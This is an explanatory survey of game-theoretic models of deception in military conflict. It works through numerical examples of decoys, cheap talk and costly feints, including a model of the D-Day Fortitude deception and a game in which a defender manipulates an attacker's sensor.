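# Game-theoretic models of deceiving an optimizing adversary

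## Deception, optimization and the games used to study them

Game-theoretic models of deception describe how one side in a conflict can change the other side's decision by shaping what that side observes. In the standard problem, a planner must choose where to place a limited defensive force. Its enemy chooses where to attack and controls part of what the planner sees. The enemy can set out decoys, send false radio messages, and hide real preparations or let some of them show. The planner may well know that some of the evidence is false. The problem is to determine how far the enemy can still mislead the planner and what the enemy must give up to do so.

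The deceiver shapes the evidence to change the target's decision. Most of the models assume that the target is an optimizing planner, which picks the action with the highest expected payoff under its own beliefs. This simplifies how a human commander decides, but it describes some planning software almost literally. White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, warns that military algorithms that forecast events and immediately act on the forecast remain vulnerable to deception. Deception doesn't require advanced technology. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls that his first task one night in January 2025, in a command post at Pokrovsk in Ukraine, was to make a fake radio call, because he and his colleagues knew that Russian forces were listening.

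### Changing a decision

In *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, the US armed forces' doctrine on military deception, the Joint Chiefs of Staff define it as actions that deliberately mislead enemy decision makers and so cause them to act, or fail to act, in ways that help the deceiver's mission. Planners are to ask whether the target will see the deceptive event, whether it will believe what it sees, and what it will then do. They should state the objective as an enemy action. One example in the manual is to make the enemy hold its armoured reserve where it cannot affect the main attack for the first 36 hours.

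A deceiver gains nothing if a general believes a false report but leaves his troops where they are. In *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a collection of studies from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) therefore separate three goals of deception: to condition the target's beliefs, to influence its actions, and to benefit from those actions. They note that writers often call a deception successful when it has achieved only the first goal, and argue for judging it by the last.

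The same work distinguishes two variants of deception. Ambiguity-increasing deception ("A-type") leaves the target with several plausible possibilities, so that it waits for more information or spreads its forces thinly. Before the invasion of Sicily in 1943, the British threatened landings elsewhere in the Mediterranean and then pretended to postpone them twice. Later German testimony suggests confusion about both the place and the date. Misleading deception ("M-type", which US doctrine calls ambiguity-decreasing) builds up one wrong possibility until the target acts on it. In 1941, Germany misled Stalin in this way by presenting its build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain and exploiting his expectation that an ultimatum would come before any attack. The historian Barton Whaley described the deceived Stalin as "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong."

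*Army Support to Military Deception* (U.S. Army, 2019) describes misleading an enemy as harder to plan than creating ambiguity, because the deceiver needs detailed knowledge of how the enemy gathers and processes intelligence. The manual recommends misleading strong-minded commanders who accept risk and creating ambiguity for hesitant ones. In practice the two kinds of deception overlap. Daniel and colleagues observe that prudent commanders seldom rely entirely on one forecast, so a plan meant to mislead them may only add to their confusion. The Allied deceptions before D-Day used both kinds at once.

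### A game with two ports

Game theory lets us express these ideas mathematically and calculate with them. In *Deception in Game Theory*, a thesis that surveys the field, Davis (2016) traces game theory to a 1928 paper by John von Neumann and the book he later wrote with Oskar Morgenstern. In its simplest form, a game has players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each combination of actions is for each player.

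Suppose that an attacker can land at either of two ports, North or South, and that the planner has one reserve force, which can hold one port. North is worth 6 to both sides and South is worth 3. If the attacker lands where the reserve is waiting, the landing fails and the planner loses nothing. If it lands at the other port, the planner loses that port, a loss of 6 for North or 3 for South.

| | Attacker lands at North | Attacker lands at South |
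|---|---|---|
| Reserve at North | 0 | 3 |
| Reserve at South | 6 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum because the attacker gains whatever the planner loses. A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other side. If the reserve always stands at North, the attacker's best response is to land at South. The planner's best response to landings at South is to move the reserve there, and the attacker then prefers North. This cycle continues as long as each side makes a fixed choice.

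It ends when both sides randomize. A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If the planner puts the reserve at North with probability two-thirds, an attacker that lands at North wins 6 one time in three, an average of 2. An attacker that lands at South wins 3 two times in three, which also averages 2, so the attacker can't do better by favoring either port. If the attacker lands at North with probability one-third, the planner loses 2 on average wherever it puts the reserve. Neither side can then gain by changing its strategy alone, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1951 that every non-cooperative game with finitely many actions has at least one equilibrium. The attacker lands at the more valuable port only a third of the time because the planner guards it more heavily.

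William Reese, in a chapter of the volume by Daniel and colleagues, explains that players randomize so that an opponent cannot work out their next move. In a zero-sum game, this works even if the opponent knows the probabilities. His example is the children's game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. The best strategy is to toss the coin. If one player announces "heads" before the toss, the other should ignore it unless there is good reason to think that the speaker lies in a predictable pattern.

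Equilibrium reasoning usually assumes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. In the port game, the table of losses is common knowledge, so each side can reproduce the other's calculation. This is a strong assumption. Davis cites an old objection by the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler that participants in real conflicts usually know only some of the available strategies and may be unable to determine the payoffs. The objection only partly applies to the planner's two-thirds mixture, which caps the planner's average loss at 2 whatever the attacker wants, provided that the planner has judged its own losses correctly and that no third port exists.

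Now let the planner see something. Before some landings it detects heavy radio traffic near North. Past experience suggests that such traffic precedes 90 percent of landings at North and 30 percent of landings at South, where it is coincidental. Out of 30 landings, 10 are at North and 20 at South. Traffic comes before 9 of the 10 and before 6 of the 20, so it occurs 15 times in all, and on 9 of those occasions the landing is at North. A planner that hears traffic should therefore raise its probability for North from one-third, the prior, to 9 in 15, or 60 percent, the posterior. This is Bayes' rule. Written as a formula, with N for a landing at North and T for traffic, it is

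P(N | T) = P(T | N) × P(N) / P(T) = (0.9 × 1/3) / 0.5 = 0.6.

Silence also changes the odds, lowering the probability of North to 1 in 15, because it comes before 14 landings at South and only 1 at North. A planner that sends the reserve to North when it hears traffic, and to South otherwise, loses South 6 times in 30 landings and North once. Its losses total 24 units, an average of 0.8 per landing, compared with 2 without the radio.

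The calculation depends entirely on the figures of 90 and 30 percent, which describe behaviour the attacker can change. It therefore matters a great deal whether the planner knows the attacker's rule for producing evidence. In some models the planner does know it, because the deceiver makes a commitment, which means it fixes its strategy or disclosure rule in advance so that the other side knows it and can rely on it. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first and a follower observes the commitment and responds. Whether commitment hurts the attacker depends on the strategy it commits to. If it openly commits to North, it meets the reserve there and wins nothing, but openly committing to its one-third mixture gives the planner no advantage.

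In *Application and Value of Deception*, Hespanha considers Stackelberg models the wrong framework for deception. They depend on trust, and a human leader's first thought would be to advertise a false policy. This objection is weaker where the follower can check the policy, for example by watching the leader's behaviour over a long period.

### What makes a planner rational, and what makes it predictable

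A rational planner in these models maximizes its expected payoff given its beliefs, which may be false. Maximizing expected payoff can mean preparing for the less likely event. Suppose the planner thinks that the probability of a landing at North is 40 percent. The expected loss is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 from leaving North open and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from leaving South open, so the planner puts its reserve at North even though South is the likelier port. It guards North if it thinks the probability of a landing there is above one-third, and South if it thinks the probability is below that.

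For a deceiver, this threshold matters more than the exact belief. An attacker bound for South needs the planner's probability for North to be above one-third, and gains nothing by adding decoys to raise it from 60 to 95 percent. The two doctrinal types of deception affect an optimizing planner differently. Ambiguity does the most harm at a probability of exactly one-third, where both options have an expected loss of 2. Misleading evidence moves the planner's belief far to one side of the threshold, where the planner expects a small loss but the actual loss can be 3 or 6.

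A planner is well modeled if the deceiver can predict its choice from its inputs. This is separate from rationality, since a foolish planner with fixed habits is easy to predict and a rational one may be hard to predict if outsiders don't know its payoffs or its prior. In another chapter of the volume by Daniel and colleagues, Reese argues that a deceiver needs either a target with stable, well-understood habits in handling information, or feedback on how the target is reading the evidence so that the deceiver can correct its own errors.

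Software may offer the first of these in an unusually pure form. A fixed program always makes the same choice from the same inputs unless its designers have built in randomness, and a deceiver with a copy can test its false evidence beforehand. The attacker's best response to the planner that follows the radio is to land at North in radio silence every time, which wins 6 for as long as the planner keeps to its rule.

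This knowledge has two limits. If the planner randomizes, a deceiver who has read its program can learn only the probabilities of its choices. And a deceiver who can predict a choice from its inputs may not control all of those inputs. Reese points out that a target usually has other channels of information, which the deceiver must either control or allow for. The worst case is a channel the deceiver does not suspect, since the target may discover the deception plan through it and use the plan against the deceiver.

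### Three measures of success

One can measure how badly a deception has misled its target in several ways. The simplest is to count how often the target's belief is wrong. In the port game, this is how often the attacker lands at a port other than the one the target thinks likelier. A second measure is the payoff the target loses, and a third is what the deceiver spends.

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, explains why a message's effects on beliefs and payoffs need to be treated separately. He calls a message deceptive if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have, and damaging if another message would have led the receiver to a better outcome. A deceptive message need not be damaging, since a receiver with worse beliefs may still take the same action.

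Any loss must also be measured against a baseline. One candidate is what the receiver would have got by ignoring the evidence and acting on its prior. Sobel rejects this as a definition of deception because a message could then count as deceptive without influencing anyone's beliefs, and a sender might have no way to avoid deceiving. When a sender reveals part of the truth, the receiver does better than with its prior alone but worse than with full disclosure. The sender has therefore helped the receiver if the baseline is the prior, but deceived it if the baseline is full disclosure. It is sensible to report the loss against both.

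The port game shows how far the numbers can diverge when the planner keeps relying on its old figures for radio traffic while the attacker changes its behaviour. In this example, the landings stay at 10 for North and 20 for South.

| Radio traffic near North occurs | Wrong port expected, out of 30 | Average loss | Compared with ignoring the radio | Compared with knowing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
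| As the planner assumes | 7 | 0.8 | 1.2 better | 0.8 worse |
| Before every landing | 20 | 2 | No difference | 2 worse |
| Only before landings at South | 30 | 4 | 2 worse | 4 worse |

Constant traffic doubles the planner's errors, but the planner does no worse than it would without the radio, when it would expect South every time and be wrong on 10 occasions. The attacker has made a useful source worthless. Only the reversed signal in the last row makes the planner worse off for having listened.

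The deceiver's spending is the easiest of the three measures to forget. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that deception often takes substantial effort and resources that a commander could have used against the enemy directly. Davis found that few game-theoretic studies treated this spending explicitly, and that none measured the risk that an opponent aware of the deception would counter it. In the port game, reversing the signal raises the attacker's winnings per landing from 0.8 with its usual traffic to 4, so any deception budget above 3.2 per landing is a waste. The game is no longer zero-sum when this spending is included, because the planner does not receive what the attacker spends on fake radio traffic. The risk is also large, because a planner who discovers the reversal can predict the next landing perfectly from the radio traffic, and the attacker then wins nothing.

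### Where the planner's mistake comes from

A planner can end up guarding the wrong port for quite different reasons, and the remedy differs with the reason.

The planner may lack a fact. It understands the game, knows how the attacker produces its evidence and calculates correctly, but it cannot see where the ships are going. Davis distinguishes two versions of this problem. Under imperfect information, a player does not know what the others have done, as in Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which neither player sees the other's pieces. Under incomplete information, a player does not know something about the others themselves, such as their payoffs or available actions. In both versions, the player knows that it lacks the information and can assign probabilities to the possibilities.

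The planner may have a wrong picture of the game. If it still believes in the 30 percent figure after the attacker has begun to stage traffic before every landing at South, it applies Bayes' rule correctly to false premises. The same is true of a planner that has never considered a third port. Assigning probabilities does not help in these cases, because the planner has left out the true possibility or given it a weight unrelated to the facts. Game theorists model such cases as hypergames, in which the players hold different pictures of the game they are playing. Davis remarks that the best deception often makes the target absolutely certain of the wrong thing.

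An adversary with all the relevant facts and correct beliefs may still optimize badly. For example, a planner may correctly assign North a 40 percent probability but choose the worse action by sending the reserve to South because South is likelier. Limits on computation have the same effect on a larger scale. Hespanha describes a player that can look only a fixed number of moves ahead. Its opponent, who sees further, offers it a line of play that looks good within that horizon but turns out badly beyond it. Human players beat early chess computers this way, although chess has no hidden information. If a program examines some branches more thoroughly than others, an opponent can also create diversions that draw its search away from the branch that matters.

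In a zero-sum game, a missing fact alone cannot make a planner worse off on average than if it had ignored the evidence, because the planner can always ignore the evidence. A planner that suspects the radio can go back to guarding North two-thirds of the time and lose no more than 2. If the planner understands the game accurately and calculates correctly, a deceiver can at most make the evidence worthless. A deceiver can make the planner do worse than if it had ignored the evidence, as the reversed signal does, only if the planner misunderstands how the evidence came about or reasons badly from it.

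## The D-Day feint as a game

In 1944 the Allies planned to invade France in Normandy and tried to convince the German command that they would land at the Pas de Calais. Calais was the natural choice because it was close to Dover and had extensive roads. Under Operation Fortitude, the Allies invented a "U.S. 1st Army Group" led by General George Patton. They placed inflatable tanks and plywood aircraft near Dover and rubber landing craft in the Thames estuary. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) lists further measures: coded radio traffic for the Germans to intercept, false information for known enemy agents, real maneuvers near the dummy army, and bombing that continued after the landings, with two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. The German command took the Normandy landings for a diversion and kept nineteen divisions at Calais after D-Day. The ruse held for several critical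 days.

Economists who have modeled this feint disagree about whether the fake army was essentially a statement, which required almost no Allied resources, or a diversion of real resources. The answer determines whether a defender who reasons correctly should give it any weight.

### Why a rational defender ignores costless claims

Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, treats the fake army as a statement. In game theory this is cheap talk, which means messages that cost nothing to send and bind no one. The attacker announces "Calais" or "Normandy" and then lands at either place. The defender hears the announcement and guards one of them. If the defender is waiting, the landing fails and is worth nothing. An unguarded Normandy is worth 1 to the attacker, and an unguarded Calais is worth a larger amount, a. The defender loses whatever the attacker wins. With a = 1.5, the attacker's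 winnings are:

| | Attacker lands at Calais | Attacker lands in Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards Calais | 0 | 1 |
| Defender guards Normandy | 1.5 | 0 |

Without announcements, this is the port game with different numbers. In equilibrium, the attacker lands at Calais with probability 0.4, the defender guards Calais with probability 0.6, and the attacker's expected payoff is 0.6.

The probability that the attacker lands in Normandy while the defender guards Calais is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The probability of the opposite mismatch, an attack on Calais while the defender guards Normandy, is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The first outcome, which occurred in 1944, is the most likely of the four possible outcomes even without deception.

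Now suppose the attacker makes its announcement. Each side can still guarantee itself the same average result as before. The attacker can toss a coin to decide what to announce and then land at Calais with probability 0.4, which gives it an average of 0.6 whatever the defender does. The defender can ignore the announcement and guard Calais with probability 0.6, which limits its average loss to 0.6. The attacker therefore gets an average of exactly 0.6 in any equilibrium.

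Suppose the announcement did carry information. The attacker announces each place half the time, and lands at Calais after 20 percent of its "Calais" announcements and 60 percent of its "Normandy" announcements. Overall, it still lands at Calais 40 percent of the time. A defender who knows these rates guards Normandy after hearing "Calais" and loses 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 on average. After hearing "Normandy," it guards Calais and loses 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 on average. Its overall average loss is 0.35. The attacker could get 0.6 by making its announcements meaningless, so it will not keep to these rates.

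The same argument rules out any other informative pattern. A defender who knows the probability of a landing at Calais can hold its loss below 0.6 unless that probability is exactly 0.4. In every equilibrium, each announcement must therefore leave the probability at 0.4, so the defender learns nothing from it. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, states the underlying principle that useful information raises the receiver's payoff, which in a zero-sum game lowers the sender's, so the sender prefers to give none.

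This result fits history poorly, because deception often succeeds even between outright enemies. Crawford asks why the Germans in Fortitude let an easily faked message from an enemy influence them, and why the Allies, if they expected the trick to work, did not feint at Normandy and take the more valuable Calais.

He finds the same pattern in *Three Kingdoms*, a Chinese novel by Luo Guanzhong. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or by the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao expects a trick, decides that the road with the fires must be the empty one, and walks into the ambush. Unlike the Allies' message, Kongming's was literally true, but he too won at the less attractive of the two places.

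### Mortal and Sophisticated players

Crawford's solution is to drop the assumption that everyone reasons all the way to equilibrium. Some players in his model are "Mortal," meaning that they start from the literal meaning of a message and reason only a few steps beyond it. The simplest defender believes the message. An attacker who expects to be believed announces Normandy and lands at Calais. A defender who expects this lie assumes the opposite of the message. An attacker who expects that response announces Calais and lands there. Apart from the defender who believes the message, these players respond optimally to the opponent they expect, but their picture of the opponent is too simple. These Mortal attackers all expect their message to mislead the defender, so they all attack Calais, the more valuable target.

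"Sophisticated" players know how common each type is and choose their best strategy accordingly. Suppose that 30 percent of attackers are Sophisticated. The other 70 percent are Mortal, half of whom announce Calais and half Normandy. Among defenders, 30 percent are Sophisticated, 40 percent believe what they hear, and 30 percent believe the opposite.

A Sophisticated attacker does best to announce Calais and land in Normandy. This succeeds against both the believers and the Sophisticated defenders, who together make up 70 percent of defenders, so the attacker wins an average of 0.7. Announcing Normandy and landing at Calais wins more when it succeeds, but it succeeds only against the believers, so the attacker wins an average of 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6.

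The Sophisticated defender guards Calais here, even though it knows that Sophisticated attackers are heading for Normandy, because it can't tell them apart from Mortals who make the same announcement. Out of every 100 attackers, 30 are Sophisticated ones who announce Calais and land in Normandy, and 35 are Mortals who announce Calais and land at Calais. The defender loses 30 × 1 = 30 by guarding Calais, but would lose 35 × 1.5 = 52.5 by guarding Normandy. Only Mortals bound for Calais announce Normandy, so the defender guards Calais in that case too.

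Crawford writes that rational players in such equilibria are not themselves fooled. The Sophisticated defender holds accurate beliefs and accepts some defeats by Sophisticated attackers in order to stop the more numerous Mortals. The attacker exploits the believers. If inverters were more common than believers, the Sophisticated attacker would announce Normandy and land there, sending a true message as Kongming did.

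Crawford's model gives a possible explanation for both puzzles. For plausible shares of each type, Sophisticated attackers never choose Calais, the more valuable target. A Sophisticated defender expects Mortal attackers to go there and guards it, so a Sophisticated attacker does better at Normandy.

The exploitation ends when Sophisticated players are common. If 80 percent of attackers were Sophisticated and all announced Calais before landing in Normandy, a Sophisticated defender who heard "Calais" would guard Normandy, and the feint would fail. Both sides then have to randomize. The other 20 percent of attackers are Mortals who always land at Calais, so Sophisticated attackers land there a quarter of the time, which restores the overall rate to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. If they also split their announcements evenly, neither announcement changes the odds. Sophisticated defenders adjust similarly,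 so that defenders as a whole guard Calais 60 percent of the time after either announcement. Sophisticated players randomize only for their own benefit, but this also protects the Mortals. A Mortal attacker now wins 0.6 on average and a Mortal defender loses 0.6, the same as everyone else.

Experiments give some support to these types. In one by Wang, Spezio and Camerer, which Crawford describes, an informed sender reported a number from 1 to 5 to a receiver whose interests partly conflicted with the sender's. Senders lied in the direction that would have helped them if receivers had believed them, but their messages were more truthful, and receivers more credulous, than any equilibrium predicts. In a betting experiment by Brocas and colleagues, where the stakes were close to zero-sum, half the subjects accepted bets, although equilibrium players would never bet. These findings concern people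 facing an unfamiliar game. Crawford accepts that players can learn to reach equilibrium with enough repetition under stable conditions, but commanders planning or awaiting a single invasion did not have that opportunity.

### A feint with real forces

Hendricks and McAfee start from the fact that a feint often uses troops who could have fought elsewhere. In their model, each side has one unit of force. The attacker sends a share x to its real target and the remaining 1 − x to the other place as a feint. The defender can't observe this division. It receives one signal, which indicates one of the two places as the site of the larger force, and divides its own force in response. The probability that the signal indicates the real target, p(x), rises from 0 when the attacker sends nothing there, through one-half at an even split, to 1 when it sends everything, so an attacker who doesn't feint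 always reveals its target.

The model can give the two battles different weights, but it is easiest to follow when only one battle matters. The attacker's payoff is then its own force at the real target minus the defender's force there.

A defender can't ignore this kind of evidence. If it did, the attacker would stop diverting troops to feints and send them all to the real target. The signal would then always be correct, and ignoring it would be a mistake. Because a feint ties up troops, the signal remains informative, whereas cheap talk becomes worthless.

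The outcome depends on the quality of the signal. Hendricks and McAfee call a signal noisy if p(x) is closer to one-half than x is, and revealing if p(x) is further away.

With a noisy signal, the attacker always feints with less than half its force. If p(x) = 1/2 + 4(x − 1/2)³, for example, the attacker does best by sending about 79 percent of its force to the real target, and the signal then indicates that target about 60 percent of the time. A risk-neutral defender, which cares only about its average result, sends its whole force to the place indicated, so the attacker's average margin is 0.79 − 0.60 = 0.19. A risk-averse defender divides its force more evenly, which helps the attacker.

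With a revealing signal, small feints don't hide the real target. Large feints also fail if the attacker makes them every time, because the defender then knows to guard the place the signal doesn't indicate. The attacker therefore has to randomize. Sometimes it sends everything to the real target, and sometimes it sends more than half its force to the feint and attacks with the rest. The defender splits its force between the two places, so the draft called this a split-defense equilibrium.

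The logic is easiest to see when the signal almost always identifies the larger force. To produce a false signal, the attacker must send just over half its force to the feint. The defender sends three-quarters of its force to the place indicated and keeps a quarter at the other. An all-out attack then meets three-quarters of the defender's force, leaving a margin of 1/4. An attack with just under half the force meets only a quarter, again leaving a margin of about 1/4. Because both plans give the same margin, the attacker is willing to randomize between them. Against a risk-neutral defender it uses them equally often, so the signal no longer changes the defender's belief about the target. The defender must still respond to the signal, since otherwise the attacker would send everything to the real target.

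The table shows the results for a risk-neutral defender. Hendricks and McAfee derived the margins for the two extremes and for the dividing line between noisy and revealing signals. The other rows come from applying their formulas to the noisy signal above and to a revealing one. The revealing signal is p(x) = 2x² up to x = 1/2, with a mirror image beyond it.

| Signal | Attacker's share at real target | Defender's share at place indicated | Attacker's average margin |
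|---|---|---|---|
| Almost uninformative | Nearly all | All | 0.50 |
| Noisy example | 79% | All | 0.19 |
| Dividing line, p(x) = x | Various | All | 0 |
| Revealing example | All or 29% | 93% | 0.07 |
| Almost perfectly revealing | All or just under 50% | 75% | 0.25 |

Less noise hurts the attacker at first and then helps. In the noisy range, the attacker uses noise to conceal its main force, so a clearer signal reduces its margin. In the revealing range, it can't conceal the larger force but can use that force as bait. A clearer signal then reduces the share of the attacker's force needed for the feint, from 71 percent in the revealing example to a little over half when the signal is clearest. The attacker would still prefer near-total secrecy, where its payoff is twice what it gets with the clearest signal.

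Hendricks and McAfee regard Normandy as an example of the noisy case. The Allies sent most of their real army to the real target, as the model predicts. Taken alone, the bombing fits the model less well, because Calais received twice as many bombs as Normandy.

### Was Fortitude cheap talk?

Crawford's account differs from the costly-feint model on three points, each in effect a criticism of it. He argues that the fake army came close to cheap talk, since dummy tanks diverted hardly any resources from the real invasion. His model also has no noise. The defender receives exactly the message that the attacker sent, and the fake army had an obvious literal meaning. Finally, he wants to explain why the Allies feinted at the better target and attacked the worse one, which a model with two symmetrical locations cannot explain.

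His point about cost holds well for the dummies but less well for Fortitude as a whole. The real maneuvers occupied real units, and bombs dropped on Calais could not be used in Normandy. Hendricks and McAfee count such diversions as a cost even when the diverted force never fights.

The objection about noise seems less persuasive. The literal meaning of the fake army was clear, but the Germans had to judge from photographs and radio intercepts how much of it existed. In slides also titled *Feints*, Hendricks and McAfee include a German aerial photograph of dummy ships and note that a feint requires an imperfect signal. A defender with a perfect view of both armies would have recognized the rubber landing craft as dummies.

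Hendricks and McAfee partly address the choice of target. An earlier version of their model let the payoffs differ between locations, because Calais was easier to attack than Normandy, and the results were qualitatively the same. However, their attacker chooses its target at random, so the model does not explain why the Allies chose Normandy. The choice may need less explaining than Crawford suggests, because even in his own game without messages, an unopposed landing in Normandy is more than twice as likely as one at Calais. One invasion is too little evidence to decide between the models.

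### Decoys, scouts and routes of approach

If a deceiver always lies, an alert opponent can infer the truth by assuming the opposite of what it sees. The deceiver should therefore sometimes show the truth, and Kuhle (2024), in *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, calculates how often. In his model, two sides each prepare one of two plans, scout the other's preparations, and can change their minds before fighting. He finds decoys most valuable against an opponent who has the initiative and can force a battle whenever its scouts report an advantage.

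Suppose that this opponent's scouts are right 75 percent of the time, so it wins 75 percent of its battles. The deceiver sets out decoys that replace the scouts' real information half the time. If the decoys always show the wrong plan, the scouts are right only 37.5 percent of the time, and an unsuspecting opponent wins 37.5 percent of its battles. But an opponent who knows about the decoys can do the opposite of what its scouts recommend and win 62.5 percent. Against this opponent, the deceiver should show its true plan with a quarter of its decoys, which makes the scouts' reports useless and holds the opponent to 50 percent. If the decoys replaced the real information every time, half of them should show the true plan.

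Other recent work studies deception through movement, where a feint requires the attacker to take a longer route. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) models an attacker that crosses a map toward one of two goals. The defender knows how likely each goal is and must commit resources to one of them at every step. The paper derives a simple rule in which the defender reinforces the more likely goal with a probability that depends on how much new progress the attacker has just made toward it, and otherwise reinforces the other goal. Under this rule, an attacker heading for the more likely goal faces, on average, at least as many resources as if the defender had known its destination from the start, whichever route it takes.

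Under this rule, only an attacker bound for the less likely goal can benefit from deception. At equilibrium on a 10-by-10 grid with odds of 60 to 40, the defender had an average of 15 units at the likelier goal when the attacker was heading there, but only 6 at the other goal when that was the real target. Rostobaya and colleagues also tested two simpler forms of deception, which military doctrine calls increasing ambiguity and misleading. When the defender expected deception, attackers did better by approaching both goals at once (increasing ambiguity) than by making an exaggerated move toward the false one (misleading).

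Players can also hide their abilities by how they move. *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies two attackers trying to reach a target area past one defender. The defender has to choose whom to intercept first, and the right choice depends on the attackers' top speeds, but it knows only lower limits on those speeds. By moving slowly, the attackers can force it to guess. From some starting positions, this gets them a better result than they could achieve if the defender knew their speeds, even if the defender believes nothing false.

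A deceiver can also put too many resources into decoys. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026) criticize methods that maximize a measure of deception at the expense of performance, which they call "deception for the sake of deception." In their model, a defender divides its resources between a real asset and decoys. It puts resources into a decoy only when delaying the attacker helps the real asset more than reinforcing it directly would.

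### Facing a sophisticated planner

In Crawford's model, the attacker gains nothing from announcements if it is common knowledge that both sides are Sophisticated. The planner guards Calais with probability 0.6 and loses 0.6 on average, as it would without any announcement.

The planner's sophistication alone does not produce this result. Suppose everyone knows that the planner is Sophisticated, but 70 percent of attackers are Mortal. The planner guards Calais whatever it hears, because all the Mortals land there. A Sophisticated attacker can then land unopposed in Normandy and win 1 every time. The planner has no reason to change its policy, since its average loss is 0.3, half of what it would be if all attackers were Sophisticated. The Sophisticated attacker wins because the planner cannot tell it from a Mortal one. It might struggle to keep passing as Mortal over repeated encounters.

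Real forces give the attacker more influence over a sophisticated planner, because the planner has good reason to react to them even when it fully understands the attacker's strategy. But the planner's loss is limited. If it could see the whole plan, it would match the attacking force and the attacker's margin would be zero. If it saw nothing and divided its force equally, the margin would be 0.5. With a signal and possible feints, the margin lies between these figures, and in the revealing case it never exceeds 0.25. A feint therefore recovers part of the advantage the attacker loses by being visible, but it leaves the planner no worse off than having no signal. This limit depends on the planner knowing how the signal responds to the forces, which an opponent could change by manipulating the sensor.

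## A defender who can manipulate the attacker's sensor

In the costly-feint model, the deceiver can't alter the rule that the signal follows. In *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information*, Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak (2000) let the deceiver interfere with the signal itself. They also reverse the roles, so a defender misleads an attacker.

The defender has three units to divide between two equally valuable sites, A and B. The attacker must strike one of them, and its cost depends on how many units it meets there: 0 for none, c1 for one, c2 for two and 1 for all three. The attacker tries to minimize this cost and the defender tries to maximize it, so the game is zero-sum. The examples below use c1 = 0.4 and c2 = 0.8 unless stated otherwise.

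### No information, and information under full control

Suppose first that the attacker sees nothing. It does best to choose a site by tossing a fair coin, because the defender could exploit any preference. If the defender puts all three units at one site, the attacker faces three units or none and loses 0.5 on average. If the defender splits them two and one, the attacker loses 0.8 or 0.4, an average of 0.6. The defender therefore splits them and chooses at random which site gets two. An attacker that knew which site had two units would strike the other and lose 0.4 instead of 0.6, so no sensor can reduce its expected loss by more than 0.2.

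Now let the defender reveal the position of one unit if it wishes, and suppose the attacker has no other source. Hespanha and colleagues sort the attacker's main options into three kinds. A blind attacker ignores what it sees. A naive attacker avoids the site where it sees a unit, on the theory that visible units indicate a strong defense. A counter-deceptive attacker strikes that site, on the theory that the defender is showing off its weaker position. The attacker's average costs against a two-and-one split are:

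| | Defender shows the lone unit | Defender shows one of the pair | Defender shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive attacker | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Counter-deceptive attacker | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Blind attacker | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The blind attacker loses 0.6 whatever the defender shows, and if the defender shows nothing, no attacker can lose less. The value of the game is therefore still 0.6. There are other equilibria with the same value. In one of them, the defender always shows a unit, choosing one from the pair half the time and the lone unit the other half.

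### A sensor that the defender controls only in part

Real camouflage is imperfect. In the third version of the game, the attacker's sensor detects a unit that the defender shows with probability p and a hidden unit with a lower probability q. It reports a site as defended if it detects at least one unit there, but it doesn't count them. For a site with n units, s of which the defender shows, the probability of a detection is

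1 − (1 − p)^s × (1 − q)^(n − s).

If p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the sensor detects a hidden pair with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. It detects a lone unit with probability 0.1 if the defender hides it and 0.9 if the defender shows it.

A defender that always hides everything reveals some information, because the sensor detects the pair more often than the lone unit. The sensor detects only the pair with probability 0.19 × 0.9 = 0.171, and only the lone unit with probability 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081. In the remaining 74.8 percent of cases, it detects units at both sites or neither, and the attacker tosses a coin. A naive attacker's expected loss is then 0.171 × 0.4 + 0.081 × 0.8 + 0.748 × 0.6 = 0.582, slightly less than 0.6.

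Always showing the lone unit is a much bigger mistake if the attacker knows about it. The sensor then usually detects only the lone unit, so the attacker strikes wherever the sensor detects something, for a payoff of 0.458.

The defender can remove the information altogether by showing the lone unit just often enough to make detection equally likely at both sites. If it shows the unit with probability x, it needs

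0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.19,

which gives x = 0.09 / 0.8 = 0.1125, or about 11 percent of the time.

| How often the defender shows its lone unit | Detection at the stronger site | Detection at the weaker site | Attacker's best rule | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.19 | 0.10 | Avoid detected units | 0.582 |
| 11.25% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 | Any | 0.600 |
| Always | 0.19 | 0.90 | Strike detected units | 0.458 |

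In the middle row, every combination of readings has the same probability whether the pair is at A or B. The attacker's posterior therefore stays at one-half, so the sensor is worthless even though it sometimes penetrates the camouflage.

The defender can't do this if showing a unit doesn't change its chance of being detected. Suppose p = q = 0.7. The sensor detects the pair with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91 and the lone unit with probability 0.7, whatever the defender does. It detects only the pair in 27.3 percent of cases and only the lone unit in 6.3 percent. A naive attacker's expected loss is 0.273 × 0.4 + 0.063 × 0.8 + 0.664 × 0.6 = 0.558.

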